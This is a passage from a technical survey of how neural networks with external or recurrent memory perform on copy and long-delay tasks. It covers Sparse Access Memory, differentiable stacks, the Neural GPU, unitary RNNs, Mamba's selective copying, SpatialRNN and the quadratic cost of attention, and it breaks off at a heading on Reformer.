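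The DNC still shares two other inefficiencies with the NTM. Every read and write involves every memory location, even those with tiny weights. Training also requires a lot of storage, because the standard method works backwards from the errors through every step and uses the contents of the memory at each one. A straightforward program therefore stores a full copy of the memory for every step.

*Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) addressed both problems with a design called Sparse Access Memory (SAM). A read head uses only the K locations whose contents best match its query, where K is usually 4 or 8. SAM finds these locations with a search index of the stored vectors instead of checking the whole memory, so search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of locations. The search is approximate and may occasionally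 miss one of the best matches.

Writes are similarly limited:

```
write weighting    w_w = α · (γ · w_r + (1 − γ) · U)
```

U puts all its weight on the location that has gone longest without a read or write, and SAM erases that location before writing there. The gate γ determines whether the head updates what it has just read or stores something new, and α sets the strength of the write. The previous read weighting w_r covers at most K locations and U adds one more, so a head changes at most K + 1 locations per step.

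During training, SAM keeps one copy of the memory and a list of the changes made at each step. During backpropagation, it undoes these changes one step at a time to restore the contents it needs. Rae and colleagues measured the saving with 64,000 locations of 32 numbers each, over 100 steps. Storing a full copy of that memory at every step would take about 205 million numbers. Storing the changes takes about 64,000 numbers, with four heads that each change at most five locations per step.

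In this test, the NTM used 29 GiB of computer memory and SAM used 7.8 MiB, a ratio of about 3,700. These figures exclude the space for setting up the memory, which for SAM is another 53 MiB. Including it lowers the ratio to roughly 490. SAM was also faster. With a million words, one forward and backward pass took 12 seconds for the NTM and 7 milliseconds for SAM, a ratio of about 1,700. Even when SAM searched the whole memory exactly, without the approximate index, it was over 100 times faster than the NTM.

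### Longer copies with Sparse Access Memory

A sparse memory could be harder to train, because only the few locations in use receive a training signal. Rae and colleagues tested this on the NTM's copy task, with 30 runs per model. SAM learned about as fast as the dense models, which read and write every location. On associative recall and a sorting task, it reached a low error sooner than they did.

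They then trained the models on a curriculum in which the strings got longer as the network improved. Whenever the average loss stayed below a threshold for a number of episodes, they doubled the maximum length. Each batch used a random length up to the current maximum, so training continued to include short strings.

Doubling the maximum length saves a great deal of time because the time per training step is proportional to the length of the string. If every stage has the same number of training steps, raising the maximum one symbol at a time to 4,096 takes about 8.4 million units of time, where one unit is the time for a stage at length 1. Doubling from 1 to 4,096 takes 8,191 units.

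SAM advanced further through the curriculum than the dense models on copying, associative recall and sorting. Rae and colleagues report the copy lengths only in a graph, on a scale that ends at 10,000. They describe the training episodes across the three tasks as thousands of steps long, so SAM probably reached copies of thousands of vectors, well beyond the 100 in the DNC experiment. But reaching a new level of the curriculum shows only that the average loss was low at the previous one, not what share of strings SAM copied without an error.

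The comparison also favours SAM because it had 2 million words of memory and the dense models had 64. Rae and colleagues chose these sizes so that all the models would use about the same amount of computer memory during training. A dense model that stores one vector per word runs out of room after 64 vectors, however well it has learned to copy. The result therefore shows that a sparse memory can handle much longer sequences on the same hardware, but not that SAM learns a better procedure.

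SAM's success is also surprising because it has neither the NTM's shift nor the DNC's links, so every read is a lookup by content. To copy in order, the controller presumably stores a distinctive mark with each vector and reproduces the marks during recall. SAM's controller is a 100-unit LSTM, whose state could help it generate the series of marks. The feedforward controllers in the DNC experiment had no such state, which may be why they depended so heavily on the link matrix.

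The largest lengths in the paper come from associative recall. On that task, the curriculum passed a length of 4,000. In a separate test, Rae and colleagues trained SAM on sequences of up to 10,000 and tested it on sequences of up to 200,000. At 200,000, its loss was much lower than the 48 bits expected from guessing, so SAM still retrieved useful information at 20 times the training length, though its answers may not have been perfect. The task is also less demanding than copying in that the model has to recall only one stored item instead of all of them.

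Rae and colleagues also built a sparse version of the DNC, with at most eight links per location in each direction. At 2,048 locations, it ran about 440 times faster than the original and used about 240 times less memory. They could not run the original with more locations because their machine ran out of memory. They tested the sparse DNC on bAbI, a set of short question-answering tasks, but not on copying.

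The bAbI results help show which of the DNC's remedies matter outside copy tasks. Each figure is the average over 15 runs:

| Model | Finds unused locations | Records write order | Average error on bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTM | no | no | 26.6% |
| Dense version of SAM | yes | no | 8.7% |
| DNC | yes | yes | 12.8% |
| SAM | yes | no | 11.5% |
| Sparse DNC | yes | yes | 6.4% |

All four models that look for unused locations did much better than the NTM, and Rae and colleagues suspect that the NTM did poorly because it can't allocate memory effectively. The links had no consistent effect. The sparse DNC did better than SAM, but the original DNC did worse than the dense version of SAM, and results varied widely between runs. Unlike these tasks, a copy task requires the model to output the vectors in the right order.

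### Stacks and queues

A year before the DNC, Grefenstette and colleagues had preserved the order of writes in a simpler way, by letting the network read only at the ends of its memory. Their stack and queue gain a new row at every step, so they never fill up. Ordinary push and pop operations are all-or-nothing, which would block gradient descent. Grefenstette and colleagues therefore give each stored vector v(i) a strength s(i) between 0 and 1. At each step, the controller sets a pop value u, a push value d and a new vector. For the stack, the rules are:

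```
pop     s(i) ← max(0, s(i) − max(0, u − Σ_(j>i) s(j)))
push    the new vector goes on top with strength d
read    r = Σ_i min(s(i), max(0, 1 − Σ_(j>i) s(j))) · v(i)
```

A pop removes a total strength of u, and a read collects a total strength of 1, both starting at the top of the stack. Suppose vector A has a strength of 0.7 and vector B, above it, has 0.5. A read returns 0.5·B + 0.5·A. A pop of 0.6 removes all of B and 0.1 of A, leaving A with 0.6. The queue uses the same formulas but starts from the oldest vector, with sums over j < i.

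On strings longer than those in training, the queue succeeded only at copying in the original order and the stack only at copying in reverse. A double-ended queue, which can add and remove items at both ends, copied all 1,000 test strings perfectly in either order. It had at most 2.5 million parameters, while the largest LSTM in the comparison had 17 million and copied only 4% of the longer strings perfectly in reverse.

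A network with the wrong memory structure for a task could still look adequate at the training lengths. The network with the stack perfectly copied 89% of strings of those lengths in their original order, but none of the longer ones. Its controller was an LSTM with its own state, which presumably handled much of the copying for the shorter strings.

At first, success also depended on the random starting parameters. If a controller begins by popping more strongly than it pushes, each vector disappears one step after it arrives. The network then never uses a vector it stored long ago, so training provides little signal for keeping one. Grefenstette and colleagues set the starting bias for popping to −1, which makes weak pops more likely. With this change, the network learned to use the stack properly on short copy strings from every starting point they tried.

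*A Taxonomy for Neural Memory Networks* (2018) compared a stack network with a network that had free access to its memory. Both performed a mirror copy, reversing strings made from five symbols. The stack network pushed each symbol and then popped them one by one. The other network wrote to scattered locations, in one example 0, 2, 7 and 13, and left the contents in place after reading them. Stepping to a neighbouring location, as in the NTM's copy procedure, would not retrieve a string stored this way.

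### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, did without a separate memory. Their network, the Neural GPU, places the whole input in its state at the start and then updates every position of the state in parallel. For an input of n symbols, the state is a grid of 4 × n cells with 24 numbers each. Each symbol enters at its own position along the grid, and after n rounds of updates the network reads the output from the same positions. Each round applies two layers of the following form:

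```
s ← u · s + (1 − u) · tanh(U ∗ (r · s) + B)
```

The symbol ∗ denotes a convolution, which combines each cell with its immediate neighbours. The gates u and r also depend on neighbouring cells. U and B are trained parameters. If u is 1, a cell keeps its old contents.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary sequences of up to 41 symbols and tested it on sequences of up to 4,001. They found no errors in straight or mirror copies at any length they tried. They also trained the network to write the input out twice, using inputs of up to 20 bits, and found no errors on test inputs of up to 2,000 bits. A video of the network's state during this task shows it moving part of the stored string along the grid at each step.

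| Network | Task | Longest in training | Longest in testing | Bits in longest test string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTM | straight copy | 20 | 120 | 960 |
| Queue | straight copy | 64 | 128 | 896 |
| Stack | mirror copy | 64 | 128 | 896 |
| Neural GPU | both | 41 | 4,001 | about 4,000 |
| DNC | straight copy | 100 | 100 | 600 |

The Neural GPU was tested at almost 100 times its training length, a far larger increase than for the other networks. But a straight copy is unusually easy for this design, because each symbol starts at the position where the network has to output it, so the network only needs to keep it unchanged. Kaiser and Sutskever note that all their models learned this quickly and generalised perfectly. The task still tests whether a symbol stays intact through thousands of rounds of updates. Kaiser and Sutskever let the gate reach exactly 1, which can help because a cell doesn't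 change at that value.

A mirror copy is a better test of the Neural GPU because the symbols have to move, with the first and last swapping places. The convolutions reach only neighbouring cells, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the string, so each symbol has time to cross it. The state also grows, by 96 numbers per input symbol, so a longer string doesn't have to fit into the same space. The Neural GPU differs in both respects from a recurrent network with a fixed-size state, so its results don't show what such a network could store.

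The models were unreliable on the harder tasks. For each task, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 models with different settings and starting points and reported the best result. Usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits, although many worked at 200. Results were also worse with ten possible symbols than with two, and the network needed 128 numbers per cell instead of 24 to learn the copying tasks with decimal digits. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) found that larger versions generalise better, but still listed perfect generalisation as a goal for future training methods.

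## Holding a few symbols through a long delay, 1997 to 2026

The copying memory task lengthens only the delay, unlike the copy tests of the NTM and its successors. It grew out of a set of long-delay problems in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper on the LSTM. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2016) gave it the form that most later work uses.

The network reads ten random symbols from an alphabet of eight, then T − 1 blanks, then a delimiter that serves as the cue to start recalling, then ten more blanks. It has to output blanks up to and including the delimiter's step, and after that the ten symbols in their original order. With three symbols and T = 5, an example looks like this (the colon is the delimiter):

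```
input     5 1 8 - - - - : - - -
output    - - - - - - - - 5 1 8
```

In the full task, the model must reproduce each symbol exactly T + 10 steps after it arrives. The symbols carry 10 × log2 8 = 30 bits in total, whatever the delay.

### The memoryless baseline

Arjovsky and colleagues average the loss over all T + 20 steps, including those on which the right output is a blank. A network that remembers nothing can still get the first T + 10 steps right at no cost, because the delimiter shows when recall begins. On each of the last ten steps, the best it can do is give every symbol a probability of 1/8, which costs ln 8, or about 2.08. Its average loss is therefore

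baseline = 10 · ln 8 / (T + 20)

| T | Baseline loss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 |
| 500 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 |

At T = 1,000, a loss of 0.020 means that the network has learned when to answer but not what to answer. The loss looks low because it is averaged over all T + 20 steps, so multiplying by T + 20 recovers the total. For example, a loss of 0.010 at T = 1,000 adds up to about 10.2 over the whole sequence, against 20.8 for the baseline. The difference is about 15 bits, so that network would have retained at least half of the payload.

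### Why the training signal fades

To learn the task, a recurrent network has to find out that an error at recall came from something it did more than T steps earlier. Training works this out by passing the error backwards through every update. With the recurrent network from the start of this report, in which U is the matrix that multiplies the old state, the effect of an early state h(t) on the loss at a later step m is

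```
∂loss/∂h(t) = ∂loss/∂h(m) · D(m)·U · D(m−1)·U · … · D(t+1)·U
```

Each D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the squashing function σ at that step. The formula multiplies the error by one factor for every step of the delay. If each factor shrinks the error by 1%, only 0.004% of it is left after 1,010 steps. If each factor enlarges it by 1%, the error ends up about 23,000 times as large. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. Experimenters can cap a gradient that explodes, but one that has vanished leaves no usable signal for training.

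The LSTM reduces the problem by carrying its memory forward through a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old contents. Nothing fades at a gate value of 1, but at 0.99 the contents and the training signal fade as in the example above. An LSTM may still learn little from distant inputs, as DiPietro, Rupprecht and colleagues showed in *Analyzing and Exploiting NARX Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (2017). They trained one with 512 units to classify images of handwritten digits from their 784 pixels, which arrived one at a time in a scrambled order. Its error rate was 7.6%, compared with 7.4% when they gave it only the last 200 pixels, so the first 584 pixels evidently did not help it.

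The number of factors in the product depends on the length of the shortest path between the two steps, and DiPietro and colleagues built a network with shorter paths. Its state at each step depends directly on its states 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 steps back, so the error can cross 400 steps in four jumps, three of 128 and one of 16. The network had an error rate of 4.5% with all the pixels and 6.0% with only the last 200, so it did use the early ones.

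### Matrices that preserve length

Arjovsky and colleagues instead kept all the steps and prevented each factor from enlarging the error. A matrix is orthogonal if multiplying a vector by it never changes the vector's length, as with a rotation or a reflection. A unitary matrix is the equivalent for complex numbers. If U is orthogonal or unitary and the slopes in D are at most 1, the error can't grow, no matter how many steps it crosses.

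This bound rules out explosion, but a slope below 1 can still shrink the error. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore chose a function that changes the size of each complex number by a learned amount, leaves its angle alone, and has no effect at the start of training. They measured gradients on a different task, adding two marked numbers from a long sequence. The unitary network at first passed the error back without loss. After 100 training iterations its gradients faded too, though much less than those of the other networks.

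Keeping the matrix unitary during training is harder, because an ordinary gradient step can change its entries so that it no longer preserves length. Arjovsky and colleagues built U as a product of simple matrices that are unitary for any values of their parameters: three that rotate each complex number separately, two reflections, a fixed shuffle, and a Fourier transform with its inverse. For a state of N complex numbers, the product has only 7N parameters.

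The experiment compared the unitary network with an LSTM and a plain recurrent network, each with about 6,500 parameters, at delays of 100, 200, 300 and 500. The unitary network solved the task at every delay without getting stuck at the baseline during training. The LSTM beat the baseline only at a delay of 100.

Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016), in *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that 7N parameters can't describe every unitary matrix. An N × N unitary matrix has N² degrees of freedom, which is more than 7N as soon as N exceeds 7. At N = 128, the product has 896 parameters for 16,384 degrees of freedom. Their own method trains the whole matrix with the update

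```
U ← (I + (λ/2)·A)⁻¹ · (I − (λ/2)·A) · U
```

where λ is the step size and A is a matrix computed from the gradient, built so that the new U is again exactly unitary.

Each network had about 22,000 parameters. The full-capacity network's loss reached zero at T = 1,000 after roughly 2,000 training iterations. At T = 2,000, its loss stayed near the baseline for about 5,000 iterations and then dropped to zero. The LSTM and the earlier unitary network remained at the baseline at both delays. The earlier network's state had 470 complex numbers and the full-capacity network's had 128, so a small state can't explain the earlier network's failure. The parameter count doesn't fully explain it either, because counting parameters proves that the earlier network can't represent some unitary matrices, but not that the copying memory task needs one of them.

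*Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio, 2019) defines the recurrent matrix as U = exp(A), the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning one whose transpose is −A. Every such exponential is orthogonal, so training can change A with any standard method and U remains orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, A has one free number, s, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle s.

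expRNN was the only network in its paper's comparison to solve the task fully at a delay of 2,000. Wisdom and colleagues had reached zero loss at the same delay three years earlier, so the gain was easier, smoother training rather than longer memory.

The LSTM's poor results in these comparisons are also partly due to training. In another set of experiments, Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016) found in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* that an LSTM with 80 units struggled to beat the baseline but eventually solved the task. An LSTM can therefore represent a solution, though it may take very long to learn one.

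### A convolutional network solves the task

A network can also pass the test without carrying a state from step to step. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, used a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer computes its value at step t from a few earlier values in the layer below, and the spacing between those values doubles from one layer to the next:

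```
layer with spacing d     F(t) = f(0)·x(t) + f(1)·x(t−d) + f(2)·x(t−2d)
```

If the spacing doubles from 1 to 256, nine such layers reach back 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 256) = 1,022 steps, enough for a delay of 1,000. The error passes back through nine layers instead of 1,010 updates, so it is much less likely to vanish.

At T = 1,000, the convolutional network had an average loss of 0.000035 per step. That amounts to about 0.036 for all ten symbols together, so the network gave each correct symbol a probability of around 99.6%. The LSTM, a plain recurrent network and the GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) had losses close to the baseline, between 0.0197 and 0.0204.

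Bai and colleagues then measured accuracy on the ten recalled symbols with smaller networks of about 10,000 parameters. The convolutional network got every symbol right at all the delays they tried. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the delay reached 50, and the GRU's did so before the delay reached 200; guessing would give 12.5%.

Bai and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have a longer memory than recurrent ones of the same size. However, their convolutional network has direct access to past inputs, as far back as its layers reach, so it doesn't have to compress them into a fixed-size state. It only has to learn to output whatever it received T + 10 steps ago. That distance is the same for every symbol in every string, so a network can solve the task by applying a fixed delay, regardless of the input's content.

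### A clock made of rotations

Recurrent networks can exploit the constant distance too. Henaff and colleagues showed how by choosing the weights of a recurrent network by hand so that it solves the task without training. At each step, the network multiplies its state by a fixed matrix and adds a vector for the new symbol, with no squashing function.

Apart from one extra number, the state consists of d pairs of numbers, and each pair marks a point in a plane. At every step, the matrix turns pair j around the origin by the angle

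angle(j) = 360° · l(j) / (T + S)

where S is the number of payload symbols and l(j) is a whole number that Henaff and colleagues draw at random between 1 and T + S. After T + S steps, pair j has made exactly l(j) full turns. The pairs turn at different speeds, but at that moment they all return to where they began, like clock hands that meet at twelve.

Take T = 9 and S = 3, which gives a period of 12 steps, and three pairs with l = 1, 4 and 9. They turn by 30°, 120° and 270° per step. Suppose a symbol's vector has the same length in every pair. The last column shows how well the vector matches its original form, where 1 is a perfect match:

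| Steps since the symbol arrived | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 30° | 120° | 270° | 0.12 |
| 2 | 60° | 240° | 180° | −0.33 |
| 5 | 150° | 240° | 270° | −0.46 |
| 12 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 1 |

Each of the K symbols in the alphabet has its own random vector of length 1. When the network reads a symbol, it adds that vector to the state, on top of the rotated vectors of earlier symbols. If Q is the rotation for one step, the state at the first step of recall is

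```
h = u(1st) + Q⁻¹·u(2nd) + Q⁻²·u(3rd) + …
```

The first symbol has completed its period and is back in its original position. The second is one step behind, the third two steps behind, and so on. To produce an output, the network compares the state with the vector of every symbol in the alphabet and chooses the best match, which should be the first payload symbol. One step later, the second symbol is back in its original position and the first has moved on. The network therefore outputs the symbols in the right order without keeping a list or a pointer into one.

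The network outputs blanks for as long as the extra number in its state is negative. Each symbol lowers this number slightly, and each blank lowers it by 1. The delimiter adds T + S + 1, which keeps the number positive until recall is over.

The symbols that are out of position still disturb the comparison a little. Henaff and colleagues estimate the typical size of this disturbance as the square root of (S − 1)/d. With S = 10 symbols and d = 128 pairs, that is 0.27, against a signal of 1 from the correct symbol. When they ran the construction 500 times at T = 500 with different payload lengths and alphabet sizes, the success rate depended on both. They found no strong dependence on the delay.

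The construction also explains why orthogonal matrices work so well. In suitable coordinates, any orthogonal matrix consists of separate rotations like these, and possibly some reflections. A random one has its angles spread around the circle, so training only has to shift each angle slightly, to a multiple of 360°/(T + S). At T = 1,000 these multiples are 0.36° apart, so every angle is within 0.18° of one. But the shift has to be precise, because an error of 0.09° per step adds up to about 90° by the time of recall.

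Henaff and colleagues tested this explanation by training linear recurrent networks. Networks that started with a random orthogonal matrix solved the copying memory task almost immediately, while those that started with the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, never solved it. Without rotation, the state is just the sum of the symbols' vectors and contains no trace of their order. The results were reversed on the task of adding two marked numbers, where order is irrelevant.

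### When the delay varies

The clock's period is T + S, so it depends on the delay. If the delimiter in the example above comes two steps early, the first symbol has turned for only 10 steps when the network must output it, and its match is −0.33 instead of 1.

Henaff and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the delimiter arrives at a random time. They knew of no explicit solution to this version that used a plain or linear recurrent network and kept its size bounded as T grows. A network that could multiply parts of its state together could track how far the clock had turned and reverse the rotation, but it would need d² extra numbers.

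In the experiment, the delimiter could appear at any point in a span of 100 steps. None of the linear networks beat the baseline, even those that had solved the fixed version at much longer delays. The LSTM learned slowly but solved the task, reversing the ranking from the fixed version. Henaff and colleagues called the result a classic example of how a detail of a synthetic benchmark can favour one model, and recommended testing new architectures on a broad set of tasks and on natural data.

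### Selective copying

Selective copying varies the timing at the other end of the delay. The payload symbols arrive at random positions among filler tokens, and the network has to output them in order without the filler. Two sequences with the same answer might look like this:

```
5 - - 1 - 8 - - :     answer 5 1 8     distances 9 7 6
- 5 1 - - - - 8 :     answer 5 1 8     distances 8 8 4
```

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made this task central to their argument for a new kind of recurrent network. They note that Jing and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as the denoising task, and that, unlike the copying memory task, it requires a network to do more than keep track of time.

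Their targets were state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that had done well on audio and other continuous signals but less well on text. A state-space model updates its state with the same matrices at every step:

```
h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)
y(t) = C·h(t)
     = C·B·x(t) + C·A·B·x(t−1) + C·A²·B·x(t−2) + …
```

The first line describes a linear recurrent network like Henaff's. The last line describes a convolution, in which the weight on each earlier input depends only on how long ago it arrived. A convolution can solve the copying memory task with a weight of 1 on the input T + 10 steps back and 0 on all others. No fixed set of weights can solve selective copying, because the distance between a symbol and its copy varies from one string to the next.

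Even if the filler adds nothing to the state, the model still multiplies the state by A at every filler step, so the stored symbols change by an amount that depends on how much filler follows them. To avoid this, the model must be able to stop updating its state when filler arrives, and it can't if A is the same for every token.

### How Mamba skips the filler

Mamba computes some of its settings afresh from each token. The most important of these is the step size Δ, which determines how much the state changes. In the simplest case that Gu and Dao analyse, the state is a single number and the rules are

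```
z     = a weighted sum of the new token's entries, plus a constant
Δ     = ln(1 + e^z)
h(t)  = e^(−Δ) · h(t−1) + (1 − e^(−Δ)) · x(t)
```

Substituting the second line into the third gives e^(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^z). If g stands for 1 − e^(−Δ), the update becomes

```
h(t) = (1 − g) · h(t−1) + g · x(t)        with g = 1/(1 + e^(−z))
```

This is the kind of gate LSTMs have used for decades. The state stays unchanged when g is 0 and is replaced by the token when g is 1. If training makes z strongly negative for filler, the filler has no effect, and the final state is the same as if the payload symbols had arrived consecutively. The distances that differed between the two example sequences are then equal.

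The gate has to close almost completely on filler. If the gate value g is 0.001 on each filler step, only about 2% of the state is left after 4,000 steps, compared with 96% at g = 0.00001.

The formula explains how the model skips filler, but a state with a single number could hardly keep sixteen symbols in order. The full model's state has many numbers, which by default start with different decay rates, so earlier and later symbols can leave different traces. It also computes B and C from the input, which gives it finer control over what enters the state and what it reads out.

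Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, 16 of which were payload symbols. The vocabulary had 16 tokens including the filler, so the payload was at most 62.5 bits. They combined three kinds of layer, S4, Hyena and S6, with different surrounding architectures. S4 is a standard state-space layer and Hyena is a long convolution, and both use the same weights at every step. S6 is S4 with parameters that depend on the input.

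| Surrounding architecture | S4 | Hyena | S6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | not tested | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 30.1% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 28.4% | 99.8% |

The H3 and Mamba architectures also contain gates, but these multiply signals at a single position and don't affect what passes from one step to the next. They helped S4 somewhat. Replacing S4 with S6 helped much more, raising accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0% without either architecture. If these figures count individual tokens and errors are independent, 97.0% accuracy means that about 61% of strings contain no errors, and 99.8% means that about 97% contain none.

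Selection changes a model's settings from token to token, so the model is no longer a convolution and cannot use the fast training method of earlier state-space models. Gu and Dao had to write a special algorithm to compensate. S6 also did considerably worse than S4 on raw audio, where samples arrive at regular intervals.

In a second experiment, Gu and Dao tested much longer delays. The model had to output the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and could ignore everything in between. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba had perfect accuracy at every length up to 1,048,576, about 4,000 times the training length. No other model worked at more than twice the training length. The answer was one token from a vocabulary of 16, or at most 4 bits. Mamba did not extrapolate this well when Jelassi and colleagues had it copy whole strings.

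### A recurrent network with waves, 2026

Research on fixed delays has continued alongside selective copying. In October 2026, Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues returned to a weakness of unitary networks in *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing*. The matrix U may preserve length, but at every step it is multiplied by the slopes in D, which depend on the input. Once some slopes fall below 1, the product D·U no longer preserves length. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in any recurrent network whose state depends in the usual way on a fixed number of earlier states and whose squashing function has slopes close to zero.

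In their network, SpatialRNN, the neurons don't act on each other directly. They write to and read from a shared medium ψ, in which signals spread like waves:

```
neurons     h(t) = σ(W·x(t) + R·ψ(t) + b)
medium      ψ(t) = M·ψ(t−1) + N·ψ(t−2) + B·h(t−1)
```

The medium depends on its last two states, as a vibrating string depends on both its position and its speed. This makes a difference to the training signal. In the simplest case, with one neuron and N = −α, the factor z by which the signal changes per step satisfies

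z² − μ·z + α = 0

The input-dependent slopes affect μ but not α. As long as μ lies between −2√α and 2√α, the equation has a pair of complex conjugate solutions whose product is α, so each has size √α. With α = 1, μ = 1.8 gives 0.9 ± 0.44i and μ = 1.2 gives 0.6 ± 0.8i, and all four numbers have size 1. The input can therefore change how fast the signal oscillates but not whether it fades. Setting α below 1 makes the signal fade at a chosen rate.

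This analysis holds the input fixed at its value at one moment. When the input changes, the signal can still grow or shrink over many steps, because a product of different matrices can do so even if each matrix alone would not. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues measured a drift of only about 6% over 783 steps in a trained network.

For the copy task, they used five tokens from an alphabet of 16, or 20 bits, followed by blanks and five trigger tokens during which the network had to answer. The whole sequence was up to 1,024 steps long. The results at that length are averages over ten runs:

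| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialRNN | 56 | 6,815 | 99.0% |
| SpatialRNN | 32 | 2,915 | 96.9% |
| SpatialRNN | 16 | 1,179 | 69.3% |
| Plain recurrent network | 64 | 5,456 | 12.8% |
| Recurrent networks with direct links up to 15 steps back | 64 | 9,552 to 17,744 | 11.1% to 14.4% |

Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The comparison doesn't include an LSTM, a unitary network or Mamba, and the full-capacity unitary network had already held 30 bits for twice as long in 2016. The delay was also fixed for a given sequence length, so the test doesn't show whether SpatialRNN could handle the variable delay on which Henaff's linear networks failed.

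A further experiment shows more directly that fading was the obstacle. In the main tests, Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues fixed α at 1 for one part of the medium. When they instead trained every α, on sequences of 128 steps, accuracy stayed at chance until one α came close to 1, and then rose quickly.

SpatialRNN retained information well but was not the most accurate network on a harder task. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues had it classify small photographs that arrived row by row in 32 steps, followed by up to 968 steps of noise. Its best accuracy with the full 968 steps was 57.8%, while two earlier recurrent networks had reached 59.0% and 60.5%. The amount of noise made no difference to its accuracy, which was limited by how much information it extracted from the photographs.

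### Persistence and capacity

All these tests combine long delays with small payloads:

| Network | Task | Payload in bits | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary network | copying memory | 30 | 520 |
| Full-capacity unitary network | copying memory | 30 | 2,020 |
| SpatialRNN | copying memory, five tokens | 20 | 1,024 |
| Mamba | selective copying | at most 62.5 | 4,096 |
| Mamba | recall of one token | at most 4 | 1,048,576 |

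By comparison, the NTM's longest test string held 960 bits.

The networks had far more storage than the task required. The state of the full-capacity unitary network contains 256 real numbers, or 8,192 bits at 32 bits each, about 270 times the 30-bit payload. The memory cells of the LSTM that failed beside it had 2,176 bits. In principle, a single 32-bit number could hold all ten symbols. A failure on this task therefore means that the information decayed or that training never taught the network to preserve it, and is little evidence of how much the network can store. Success shows that 30 bits can survive 2,000 updates and that a training method can teach a network to preserve them.

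Capacity is separate from persistence, a distinction Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues also draw. They write that a network in which every past input can influence the present may not preserve that influence for long. Even if the influence lasts, they add, a state of fixed size and precision can't retain an indefinitely long history without loss. The LSTM's failure on longer strings in the 2014 experiments could reflect poor persistence, too little capacity or both.

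In Henaff's clock, a longer delay changes only the angles of rotation, so the state can stay the same size, but a longer payload increases the disturbance from symbols that are out of position. With 128 pairs, the estimated disturbance is 0.27 for ten symbols and 0.88 for a hundred, nearly as strong as the signal. Bringing it back to 0.27 for a hundred symbols would take about 1,400 pairs, eleven times as many.

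## Perceiver AR mirrors 65,535 random bytes, 2022

An attention model can read every earlier token directly, so it doesn't have to preserve the data to be copied through thousands of updates. But long inputs require a lot of computation because the model scores every token against every other token. Researchers at Google Research and DeepMind reduced this computation in Perceiver AR by letting only one layer read the whole input. They then tested it on a mirror copy hundreds of times longer than those used to test the NTM and the DNC.

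### Softmax attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, a network built from attention layers. Each layer multiplies the vector of every token i by three trained matrices, which gives a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). The layer compares the query of one token with the keys of all the others and returns a weighted average of their values:

```
score     s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d
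weight    w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(s(i, m))
output    o(i) = Σ_j w(i, j) · v(j)
```

Here d is the number of entries in a query. The second line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The calculation resembles the NTM's content lookup, except that each token has separate vectors for matching (the key) and for reading (the value). In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask removes every token after i, so the answer can't influence the prediction. Most layers run several sets of these matrices, called heads, in parallel.

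To copy a symbol, a head has to put nearly all its weight on one token. Suppose that token's score is higher than all the others by g, and the others are equal. With n tokens, its weight is 1/(1 + (n − 1)·e^(−g)). The lead it needs for a weight of 99% grows slowly:

| Tokens to choose from | Lead needed for a weight of 99% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 |
| 1,024 | 11.5 |
| 131,072 | 16.4 |

A lead of 11.5 would give the right token a weight of only 44% among 131,072 tokens, so longer inputs require sharper attention. But the formula does not depend on the distance between two tokens. During training, the error also passes from an output to its source in a single step, however far apart they are.

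### Why the cost is quadratic

An input of n tokens has n² pairs of queries and keys. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), the time for one layer grows as n²·d + n·d², where d is now the length of both the token vectors and the queries. The second term is the time spent computing the queries, keys and values. The first term is larger once n exceeds d, and at d = 1,024 and n = 131,072 it is 128 times as large as the second.

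Memory can run out even sooner. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020), in *Reformer*, calculated that the attention weights for one sequence of 64K tokens (65,536) take up 16 GB when stored as 32-bit numbers. Doubling the length raises this to 64 GB. A program can avoid storing all the weights by handling one query at a time and recalculating them during training, but it still has to compute every score.

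*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no method can compute softmax attention in substantially less than quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no algorithm for logical satisfiability problems is much faster than trying every possible assignment. The paper also proves similar limits for several approximations. A much faster layer therefore has to compute something other than softmax attention, or compute attention for fewer tokens.

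Letting each token attend only to its r nearest neighbours reduces the number of pairs to n·r. Information then needs about n/r layers to cross the input, or 128 layers for 131,072 tokens and a window of 1,024. Copy tasks expose this weakness, and two groups used them in 2020 to test more efficient forms of attention that still connect distant tokens.

### Reformer: attention within hash buckets

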